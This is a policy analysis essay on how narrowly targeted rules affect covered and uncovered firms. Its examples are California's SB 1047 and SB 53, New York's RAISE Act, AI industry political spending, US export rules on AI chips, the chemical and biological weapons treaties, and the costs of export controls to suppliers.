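Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned most loudly against the bill, and Y Combinator both owned part of OpenAI, a covered firm, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Transformer found that every major AI company, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, either was lobbying against the bill or belonged to an association that was, but cautioned that members do not necessarily share an association's position.

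### Who supported it

A few companies that SB 1047 would not have covered supported it. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* names the startups Imbue, Magic.dev and Notion as supporters, along with labour unions, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, and Elon Musk. Imbue and Magic.dev trained their own models, so a cost on larger competitors could have helped them. Notion, which makes note-taking software, mostly buys AI models from others and had no such advantage to gain. There is no good evidence of what motivated any of the three. Far more startups opposed the bill than supported it, although the raising-rivals'-costs argument gives startups a reason to want it. Most AI startups build products on top of large models and do not compete with OpenAI or Google to make them.

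Critics of SB 1047 had claimed that it would protect the largest firms from competition. After OpenAI opposed the bill, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, challenged them to withdraw the claim. OpenAI's opposition is good evidence that it did not expect to benefit from the bill.

Anthropic asked for changes before saying that the bill was good on balance. The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener liked most of Anthropic's suggestions but was reluctant to give up enforcement before any harm had occurred. The bill would have covered Anthropic, but the company already met many of its requirements. Such a rule adds little to the costs of a company in that position and more to the costs of rivals that do less, as Salop and Scheffman described. Anthropic's founders had also warned about AI risks for years before the bill, so the company could have had both the moral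 motive of a Baptist and the commercial motive of a bootlegger.

### Governor Newsom's objection to narrowness

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and criticised its narrow coverage, which supporters had presented as its main political advantage. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

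In the same message, Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. So he thought the bill covered too few models and regulated those too broadly. Fortune (2024) reported only that he found it too broad.

The first objection has some force. Sastry and colleagues, who favour narrow rules, make the same point about specialised models. But it supports adding a rule on small models, and a veto leaves both large and small models unregulated. Wiener replied in roughly this way, saying that companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. He also told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms in question, such as shutting down the electric grid, and that the issue in the bill was whether large models should be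 allowed to make that easier. On this view, a model's size matters because it affects how much help the model can give, and the bill did not have to address every route to the same harm.

A false sense of security would be harmful if it made legislators less likely to regulate smaller models later. This effect is hard to test, but nothing since suggests it. California and other states have kept passing many kinds of AI laws.

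Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 is the best reason to doubt that SB 1047's narrow scope was decisive in his veto. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The bill, also by Wiener, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and does not regulate smaller models. In the meantime, Newsom had appointed a group of expert advisers led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had founded a startup, World Labs, and had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group recommended more transparency from developers, and SB 53 followed that approach.

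### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not require audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation.

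This is partly the result of bargaining. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the concessions legislators made to opponents. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation, which matters directly to firms that fear being covered later.

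SB 53's revenue test spares startups some duties that SB 1047 would have imposed. Under SB 1047, a startup with no sales that spent $100 million on training would have taken on every duty. Under SB 53, it takes on only the lighter ones until its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. But SB 53 has no cost test, so any company that reaches 10^26 operations in training comes under the law, however cheap that becomes.

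New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, with fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her opening proposal replaced the bill with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators got some of the original provisions restored, and she signed the bill in December 2025. The fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The definition of a covered developer changed to California's revenue test, according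 to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large ones must register through a state website that opened in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The revenue test counts the whole company and its affiliates, so Google and Meta would meet it on advertising revenue alone.

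Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. OpenAI moved further, from opposing SB 1047 to supporting a 2026 Illinois bill modelled on the California and New York laws. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill too. According to the Daily Herald, the Illinois House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it. The bill even restored the annual independent audit that California had dropped.

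TechNet, a trade association that represents technology executives, was more hostile to the rule than two of the most affected companies. It complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Springfield Business Journal. If it had simply followed the covered firms, it would have stayed quiet. Perhaps it was speaking for other large members, or for members that feared a later, wider law would subject them to the same audits.

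### Political spending against state laws

Besides writing letters, the companies and investors that disliked state AI laws launched Leading the Future in August 2025. It is a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network advocates light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its first target states were New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Fortune*, and its supporters included the AI search company Perplexity.

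Investors not covered by the state AI laws supplied much of the money for the campaign against state regulation. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Their firm does not develop AI models, so the laws impose no duties on it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also large donors. Brockman was funding this campaign while OpenAI was supporting a state bill in Illinois.

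Published totals for the network vary because they count different things. The network raised $50.1 million in 2025 according to federal filings, but said it had raised more than $125 million, as Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported. A network's own figure can include pledges and money given to affiliated nonprofits, which do not have to disclose their donors.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary, more than the $4.97 million Nvidia reported spending on all its federal lobbying in 2025. The RAISE Act was already law by then and capped fines for later violations at $3 million, so defeating Bores could not have saved anyone $8 million in compliance costs under that act. The spending makes more sense as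 a warning to other legislators or an attempt to keep a supporter of stricter rules out of Congress.

Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting Bores. It has significant backing from Anthropic, though Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred a related nonprofit from using its donations on elections. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act.

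Opponents' spending also seems to have attracted money to the other side. A week after the primary, Public First's nonprofit arm said it had raised $20 million in ten days and attributed this to a backlash, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center, which supports tighter limits on such spending, counted more than $180 million given by AI developers, executives and investors to political groups on both sides before the 2026 midterm elections, in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. None of the three state laws has been repealed or struck down, although nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

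### Narrow coverage or lighter duties?

SB 53 and SB 1047 differed at least as much in their duties as in whom they covered, so SB 53's narrower coverage may not be why it passed where SB 1047 had failed. Later bills help to separate the effects of coverage and duties, because they kept roughly the same coverage but made the duties heavier again.

| Bill | Covered developers | Main duties | Position of covered developers | Outcome |
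|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, annual audit, ban on unreasonably risky releases | Google, Meta and OpenAI critical or opposed; Anthropic in favour on balance | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published plan and reports | Anthropic in favour | Law |
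| RAISE Act as amended, New York | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, with registration and 72-hour reporting | Leading the Future opposed its co-author | Law |
| Illinois, 2026 | Similar to SB 53 | As in SB 53, with an annual audit | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | Law |
| Massachusetts proposal, 2026 | Large developers | Outside evaluation every four months | Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI | Proposed |

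For covered firms, the duties a rule imposes seem to matter more than how few firms it covers. The Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that this put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI. OpenAI accepted an annual audit in Illinois but resisted the much more frequent evaluation in Massachusetts. Both bills cover only a few large developers, so narrow coverage cannot explain the difference.

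The evidence on uncovered firms is weaker. Startups opposed SB 53 much less loudly than SB 1047, and the revenue test gave them less to fear. But the lighter duties also helped them. SB 53 requires a company to disclose how it handles risks but does not forbid it to release a model, so Meta had less reason to withhold the free models that startups use. Both changes came in the same bill, and no state has yet tried heavy duties with a $500 million revenue threshold on a scale that would show which change quieted the startups, though Massachusetts may come closest.

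Neither change satisfied the investors behind Leading the Future, who kept spending after SB 53 became law. They object to state regulation as such and to what may follow from it. They have some grounds for concern, because a later legislature can broaden a narrow rule. In October 2026, before the RAISE Act had taken effect, two New York legislators proposed to go beyond it, according to PYMNTS's *New York Bill Would Raise AI Safety Regulations* (2026).

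## Compliance cost inside and outside the rule

A startup can tell within minutes whether California's SB 53 covers it, because it knows its own revenue and how much computation it used to train its models. Under some narrow rules, it is much harder for a firm to show that it isn't covered. A factory that receives an order for an advanced chip may not know how powerful the finished product will be, but US export controls now require it to find out before it ships anything. Supporters of narrow rules usually estimate what the few covered firms will pay, but they tend to leave out what other firms pay to show that the rule does not apply to them.

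### Covered firms and screened firms

Call a firm "screened" if a rule does not restrict its products but it still has to spend money to establish that. The total compliance cost is then

total cost = (covered firms × cost per covered firm) + (screened firms × cost per screened firm)

In an invented example, a rule restricts 5 firms, which each spend $20 million a year on licences, audits and security. Another 5,000 firms that make similar products each spend $50,000 a year on tests and legal advice.

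| | Firms | Cost per firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 5 | $20 million | $100 million |
| Screened | 5,000 | $50,000 | $250 million |

Firms outside the rule pay $250 million of the $350 million total compliance cost, although each pays only $50,000, compared with $20 million for each covered firm. Exempting four of the five covered firms would save at most $80 million. Cutting the screening cost for each firm outside the rule from $50,000 to $20,000 would save $150 million without exempting anyone.

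Some firms can screen their products much more easily than others. Suppose that 4,900 of the 5,000 firms make products so far below the threshold that they can confirm it from the specifications, for $1,000 each, while the other 100 make products close to the threshold and spend $500,000 each. Screening now costs $54.9 million, of which those 100 firms pay $50 million. A regulator estimating the cost of a narrow rule therefore needs to know how many products fall just below the threshold.

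The formula leaves out the regulator's own spending and the sales that firms lose while they wait for an answer.

Nearly all of a rule's cost can fall on firms that have to check whether it applies to them. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to any company at least half owned by one or more of them. In its comments that October, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) estimated that this added thousands and possibly tens of thousands of companies, which BIS had not named. Exporters of ordinary goods had to investigate who owned their customers, using commercial screening services that often disagreed. BIS suspended the change for a year that November, under a trade truce with China. The rule was broad because it applied to almost any product, so a rule on a few kinds of chip ought to cost the firms outside it much less.

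### How an order would have moved through the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. It wrote in the preamble that the rule would "not affect the vast majority of AI technology". In April the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) called that claim "simply incorrect". The association said the rule set up worldwide licensing for mainstream computing products, "for both data center and consumer products", and also covered older chips used in gaming, education and farming.

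Both descriptions depend on the exceptions. The rule required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world and then released most sales from that requirement. An exporter would have worked through roughly these questions:

1. **Did the maker design or market the chip for data centres?** If not, an exception let the exporter ship it without a licence, except to China and other countries under US arms embargo. The conditions are in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text.
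2. **Where are the buyer and its ultimate parent company based?** Buyers from the United States and 18 allies could have as many chips as they wanted, though they had to sign a certificate promising not to pass them on. Buyers from China and the other embargoed countries could expect a refusal. Most of the world fell in between, and the remaining questions applied to it.
3. **Is the order small?** Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.
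4. **Has BIS approved the buyer in advance?** A company from the United States or an allied country could apply to become a "universal validated end user" and then build data centres around the world on one authorisation. A company from a middle-group country needed a separate authorisation for each country, which allowed it the equivalent of 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years.
5. **Has the buyer's country reached its cap?** Each middle-group country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume that it should approve licences until sales reached the cap and deny them afterwards, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's client alert.

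Poland was in the middle group. A Polish university that wanted 1,000 H100s would have needed no licence, while a Polish cloud company that wanted 10,000 would have needed one and used a fifth of the national cap. Chips that went to buyers approved in advance did not count towards the cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A government could also double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security.

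BIS was closer to the truth about what the rule restricted. In the ChinaTalk podcast discussion *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Lennart Heim, a RAND Corporation researcher and one of Sastry's co-authors, said that the middle group faced controls only on data-centre chips and that gamers in India or Saudi Arabia would be fine. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, added that the rule left out self-driving car chips and older data-centre GPUs.

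The SIA was more accurate about what companies would have to check. A powerful gaming chip could exceed the performance threshold, so its seller would have to establish that the exception applied. To sell such chips to China under an exception, companies already had to give BIS 25 days' notice and documents showing how they had designed and marketed the chips. In most countries, a gaming company would have lost no sales because of the rule, but it would still have needed some legal work to comply.

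The White House made a similar claim about small buyers in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), saying that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below the 1,700-GPU limit. This counts orders, not chips. If 99 customers each order 100 chips and one orders 100,000, the exempt orders are 99% of all orders but only 9% of the chips. The claim still supports the compliance prediction, because paperwork depends more on the number of orders than on the number of chips.

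### Exceptions that were costly to use

An exception saves money only if a company can use it cheaply, and much of the SIA's complaint was that the exceptions were hard to use. The one for small orders did not apply to sales through distributors, even when the chipmaker knew who the final customer was. It also defined "ultimate consignee" differently from how export control staff already used the term. Another exception let companies move chips between countries while making or storing them, but not for repairs.

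The caps, which gave India and Luxembourg the same allocation, would have added costs of their own. The SIA expected companies to apply early and for more chips than they needed, to secure a place under the cap and shut out competitors, and it warned that one large cloud company could use up a whole country's allocation. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former lawyer for the chipmaker TSMC, also predicted that companies would apply before they had a firm deal. BIS would then have had to keep each country's running total based on applications that might never become sales.

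For the largest companies, the rule might have reduced paperwork. Heim pointed out that Microsoft had previously needed a licence for each shipment of chips to the United Arab Emirates, and could now get one authorisation for the whole world, but the conditions were heavy. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a company with this universal status had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company also had to keep half of its controlled chips in the United States. Approved companies had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for its cloud suppliers, and account for their chips twice a year.

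Goodrich thought the big cloud companies would manage easily, since they had large legal teams and already met the security standard. He doubted that a small cloud supplier in Nepal would get through the process. Much of the cost of an application is the same whether a company wants 5,000 chips or 300,000, so the cost per chip is far higher for the small applicant. The SIA said this would concentrate the market in a few large cloud companies. That would have been an example of raising rivals' costs, as described by Salop and Scheffman. Even so, the discussion's host noted that Google, Amazon and Microsoft did not support the rule, although it could have removed many of their competitors.

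Small sellers seem to have had the same problem with the much narrower rule of January 2026, which opened the way for H200 sales to China. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* called the rule "narrowly defined" and "compliance-heavy", and predicted that it would hurt smaller manufacturers and benefit Nvidia and AMD.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply. Kessler told enforcement staff to ignore the rule, and BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Companies had spent four months preparing for duties that never applied, and nobody can measure what the full rule would have cost. But Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations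 for Companies* explains that BIS published three guidance documents on the same day, asking companies to check more carefully that their chips would not reach US adversaries.

### Making chip factories check their customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, was a companion to the AI Diffusion Rule and outlasted it. It applies to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and to the firms that package the finished silicon. BIS wrote it after chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US export restrictions.

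A foundry has trouble knowing what it is making, because its contract may forbid it to study the customer's design, and the design file may not reveal the chip's performance. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). A front company could order chips with just under 50 billion transistors, describe them as something harmless, and pay another firm to package them into a more powerful product.

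BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packager that wants to export a logic chip made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or below must presume that it is a data-centre AI chip and needs a licence. As BIS wrote the rule in January 2025, an exporter could overcome that presumption in three ways:

- **A trusted designer.** BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Apple, Nvidia, Tesla and Boeing. Other designers from Taiwan and allied countries also qualified for the first 15 months, if the foundry reported on them to BIS every quarter. After that they had to apply for approval, and the application protected them for only 180 days.
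- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry could package the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises in later years for products without high-bandwidth memory.
- **Packaging by an approved firm.** One of 24 approved packagers could make the same attestation.

Process generation and transistor count are poor measures of what a chip can do for AI, but a factory can check them without trusting its customer. BIS put most of the reporting on foundries because few of them can make advanced chips, but those few have to screen an enormous number of products. The 16/14-nanometre generation dates from the mid-2010s, and phones, laptops, cars and network equipment all contain chips made with it or a newer one. Sastry and colleagues estimated that AI chips were less than 1% of chips made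 at 7 nanometres or below in 2022, so they must be an even smaller share of all chips made at 16/14 nanometres or below.

The list of approved designers removes most of that work. TSMC does not have to investigate Apple's phone processors, and BIS expected most designers to continue without licences, because Taiwan and allied countries provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue. The burden falls on designers that are too new or obscure to be on the list, or are from countries that do not qualify. CSIS points out that a foundry may be unable to export an ordinary chip well below the performance threshold because nobody BIS trusts will vouch for it.

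In its March 2025 response, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS to exempt several products that no one would use to train an AI model: chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, the test chips that foundries make to check their own machines, and shared prototype wafers, on which several designers split the cost of a trial run and each receive a few hundred pieces of silicon. It also complained that a foundry sometimes needed the packager's attestation about the finished product before it could send the packager the silicon.

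These are mostly requests for cheaper ways to qualify for exemption from the rule, and granting them would cut the screened firms' compliance costs without exempting any data-centre AI chip. The exemption for small chips carries more risk than the others, because a packager can join several small pieces of silicon into one powerful product. The SIA anticipated this and offered to limit the exemption to chips without high-bandwidth memory or an equivalent connection between pieces.

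Rules can also multiply each other's costs. The SIA described a hypothetical production run in which silicon with 0.9 million TPP passed through several countries before becoming finished chips. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have counted against each country's cap, for a total of 2.7 million TPP. The manufacturing exception would presumably have prevented this for approved designers, so the problem would have remained for the same smaller and newer firms.

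### BIS's own estimates and staff

BIS expected the Foundry Due Diligence Rule to add very little paperwork. It predicted 375 more licence applications a year and 1,704 more submissions of other kinds. The other submissions would take 385 hours in total, or under 14 minutes each. At BIS's standard figure of 29.4 minutes per licence application, the applications would add another 184 hours. The worldwide total would be less than a third of one full-time employee's year.

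American law requires agencies to make these estimates for their forms, but the estimates cover little more than filling in and sending the form. Finding out what to write takes more work. The vetting form asks, for example, whether the customer's phone number and address are in different countries, whether the customer shares a site with a military facility, and whether its managers overlap with those of a restricted company. If gathering the answers took ten hours per submission, the 1,704 submissions would take about 17,000 hours. That would still be a small burden for the chip industry, although it leaves out legal advice, lost orders and delays.

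BIS did not publish a wider estimate. The law exempts export controls from the usual requirement to analyse the effect on small businesses, so BIS did not prepare an analysis for the firms most likely to struggle.

The agency had fewer than 600 employees when it wrote both rules, with about a dozen export control officers abroad. It handled roughly 38,000 licence applications in 2023, so 375 more would be an increase of about 1%. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required much more work from it. CSIS doubted that BIS could track how many chips each buyer had received under the small-order exception, because the agency would have relied on buyers to report their own totals, and a buyer that had reached its limit could order through another company.

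A small agency has good reason to prefer presumptions. If BIS had to prove that a chip was dangerous, it would have to pay for engineers and investigators, whereas a presumption makes the exporter pay to prove that the chip is harmless. But BIS still has to answer the firms that cannot prove this, and a slow answer is costly too. In October 2025 the SIA said that BIS had slowed or stopped processing applications for some markets, and that SIA members were waiting for licences worth billions of dollars.

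### How the chemical weapons treaty sorted an industry

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, had a harder screening problem than BIS. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but thousands of ordinary plants make, or have the equipment to make, chemicals that could go into them. The negotiators therefore graded the duties by how dangerous a chemical is and how much ordinary use it has.

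| Category | Example | Plants declare above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 grams a year | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2: some peaceful use | Thiodiglycol, used in ink | 1 tonne a year for most chemicals | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: large-scale peaceful use | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Much of the rest of the industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some types | 200 tonnes |

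Plants in the bottom row mostly send in a short annual form that does not name their products. Worldwide, roughly 5,000 sites are open to routine inspection, and more than four-fifths of them are in that row. Inspectors visit about 240 sites in a normal year. At that rate they would visit the average site once in 20 years, although they visit plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals more often. A visit to a Schedule 3 or bottom-row plant lasts no more than 24 hours.

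Before ratification, the US government estimated that about 2,000 American companies would have to file a declaration and that only about 140 of them were likely to face routine inspections. Opponents put the number of affected companies as high as 8,000. The dispute was over the number of screened firms in the formula, but the form was so short that even the higher figure implied a modest total cost.

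The main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had worked with American negotiators since the 1980s. Its members hosted trial inspections, and it helped design the declarations and the rules that protect confidential information. It then campaigned for ratification, which the Senate approved by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997.

The industry also had commercial reasons to support the treaty. Members would stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that stayed out, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify the treaty. Western firms had also been embarrassed in the 1980s, when their chemicals turned up in Iraq's weapons programme. Like the Montreal Protocol, the treaty bound foreign competitors too. Low compliance costs made the treaty easy to support, but they were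 probably not the main reason the industry lobbied for it.

### Why the biological inspection protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. By spring 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages, which would have made countries declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some vaccine plants and other facilities. Inspectors could have made up to about 120 visits a year, half as many as chemical plants receive. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed, so no site ever made a declaration or received a visit under it.

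The American drug industry had opposed routine visits for years. Its trade association, PhRMA, was willing to accept investigations where there was evidence of a violation, but not random visits to plants that nobody suspected. The same association had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it did not object to international inspection in general.

One explanation is that dangerous biological production is harder to separate from ordinary production. An army needs tonnes of nerve gas, so a threshold in tonnes spares most chemical plants. But someone with a small vial of bacteria and a fermenter can grow a dangerous stock within weeks, and the same fermenter can make vaccines or antibiotics. A limit on quantity would therefore have been useless, so the negotiators had to choose sites by their equipment and activities, which brought ordinary drug plants much closer to being covered.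 Data-centre AI chips are more like chemicals in this respect, since training a leading model takes thousands of them. But a piece of silicon on a wafer is more like a vial of bacteria, because its use depends on what someone does with it later.

Trade secrets are another possible explanation. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows, and PhRMA feared that visitors would discover it. Chemical companies have secrets too, and the Chemical Weapons Convention protects them by letting a plant negotiate what inspectors may see. The draft protocol had similar protections, which PhRMA thought inadequate. American drug plants already admit inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration, but those inspectors work for the U.S. government and can go to prison for revealing what they learn.

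The two explanations overlap because separability affects both how many firms there are to screen and how much each screened firm must reveal. A chemical inspector can often answer the question by checking records and testing for a few listed substances, whereas a biological inspector may have to look closely at the process that the company wants to hide.

Neither explains why the talks ended when they did. European drug companies raised many of the same objections, and their governments supported the draft anyway. The Bush administration said that the protocol would not catch cheats, which had not been the drug companies' complaint, and that it would put business secrets and national security at risk. Washington also had its own secrets to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running classified biodefence projects, one of which had built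 and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

The American decision to reject the biological protocol was therefore the immediate cause of its failure, and industry opposition made that decision easier. Two treaties are too few to show how much the nature of the product contributed. Separability probably did more to keep the cost of complying with the chemical treaty low than to win it support. The chemical industry stood to lose export sales if the United States stayed out of that treaty, while the biological protocol offered drug companies no comparable reward for accepting inspectors.

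## Collateral damage to other products, suppliers and countries

Compliance spending is only part of what a rule costs. A chipmaker that may not sell to one country loses revenue, its suppliers may lose orders, and the country that lost the chips may retaliate against an unrelated industry. The damage prediction is that these losses stay small if the rule covers few products. The prediction is mostly right for the sales that a rule prevents, whose value economists can estimate with a short formula. It is much less reliable for losses to foreign rivals and losses from retaliation.

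### The value lost with prevented sales

When a rule makes a product more expensive, some people stop buying it. They lose the value they got from it above its old price, and no one else gains that value, so economists call it a deadweight loss.

Suppose buyers purchase Q units at a price P, so that revenue R is P × Q. A rule then raises the cost of each unit by a proportion t, and sellers pass on the whole increase. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%, so the number of lost sales is ε × t × Q. The first buyer to give up had barely wanted the product at the old price and loses almost nothing. The last buyer to give up would have paid nearly the new price and loses nearly t × P. On average, each lost sale destroys half of t × P, so

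deadweight loss = ½ × ε × t² × R

The cost increase is squared because a larger increase drives away more buyers and also hurts each of them more.

Two invented rules, each raising costs by 20%, show how narrowness matters:

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue covered | $500 billion | $10 billion |
| Elasticity of demand | 1.5 | 5 |
| Deadweight loss | $15 billion | $1 billion |
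| Loss as a share of revenue covered | 3% | 10% |

Demand is more elastic under the narrow rule because buyers can switch to a similar product that it does not cover. If every kind of chip becomes more expensive, they can respond only by buying fewer. The narrow rule therefore destroys much less value in total than a rule on all chips, but more than three times as much per dollar of covered sales.

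The formula treats demand as a straight line, which is a rough approximation for price changes this large. With an elasticity of 5, it implies that a 20% price increase would end all sales of the narrow product. If the elasticity instead stayed constant at 5, about 40% of sales would survive and the loss would be about $0.5 billion. A constant elasticity also lowers the broad rule's loss to about $11 billion, which is still much larger.

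Deadweight loss also leaves out the extra cost that the remaining buyers pay. If the 20% is a tax, the government receives that money, but if it covers testing and paperwork, it uses up labor. Under the broad rule, the extra cost on the 70% of sales that remain totals $70 billion, nearly five times the deadweight loss. Avoiding this cost is probably the best economic argument for a narrow rule.

The result per dollar reverses when a government bans a sale instead of raising its price. With straight-line demand, a ban costs buyers R ÷ (2ε), where R is revenue and ε is the elasticity of demand. That is 10% of revenue at an elasticity of 5 and 33% at 1.5. Buyers who can switch easily lose little, but a weapons programme may be able to switch just as easily, in which case the ban achieves little.

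An export control is meant to prevent some sales, so part of the loss is intended. If a quarter of the $1 billion loss came from sales the government wanted to stop, the collateral damage would be $750 million. Governments also tend to ignore foreign buyers' losses, though these are real too.

Finally, the formula assumes that a product sells for about what it costs to make one more. Nvidia keeps roughly 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to make its products, so a lost sale also costs the company most of the price. The damage to sellers therefore depends heavily on whether they can find another buyer.

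### American suppliers that lost Chinese customers

*Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), provides the most thorough evidence on this. It matches 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes on BIS's lists of restricted buyers with a commercial database of which firms supply which. American companies need a licence to send controlled goods to most of these buyers, and BIS usually refuses.

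The researchers estimated how each supplier's shares normally moved with the market, then compared that with how they moved in the 20 trading days after BIS listed one of the supplier's customers. The sample covered 250 such cases and 156 American suppliers between 2010 and 2022. The shares fell 2.5% more than the market would explain, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across all the suppliers.

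They then compared affected suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. Over the following three years, the affected suppliers' revenue fell 8.6% and their employment fell 6.6% relative to those firms. Investment in buildings and equipment didn't change significantly. Banks made fewer fixed-term loans to the affected suppliers and charged them higher interest.

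Much of the damage went beyond what the rule required. Affected suppliers cut off Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended 50% to 75% more of those relationships than the comparison group and started 60% to 68% fewer new ones with Chinese firms. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared unlisted customers might resell goods to listed ones or be listed next. The suppliers did not make up for the losses with new customers in the United States or in friendly countries.

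These numbers may not apply directly to a narrow rule on chips. BIS's lists restrict sales of many kinds of goods to particular buyers, while the AI chip controls restrict sales of a few products to a whole country. A fall in market value also reflects the profit investors expect a firm to lose, some of which may go to rivals. The comparison of revenue and jobs includes only suppliers whose shares reacted noticeably to the listing, which excludes 17 of 156 cases. That probably makes the average effect look larger, though the reported results without this restriction are similar but noisier.

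The finding that suppliers avoid customers they could legally serve seems more likely to carry over, because it depends on suppliers' fear of making a mistake. A precise threshold might reduce that fear for a chipmaker, which can measure its own products, but it wouldn't help the chipmaker predict where a customer will send them.

The losses also reach people who do not own chip stocks directly. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli's *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* found that mutual funds holding the affected suppliers' shares had lower and more volatile returns.

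### Nvidia's H20 and the shortage argument

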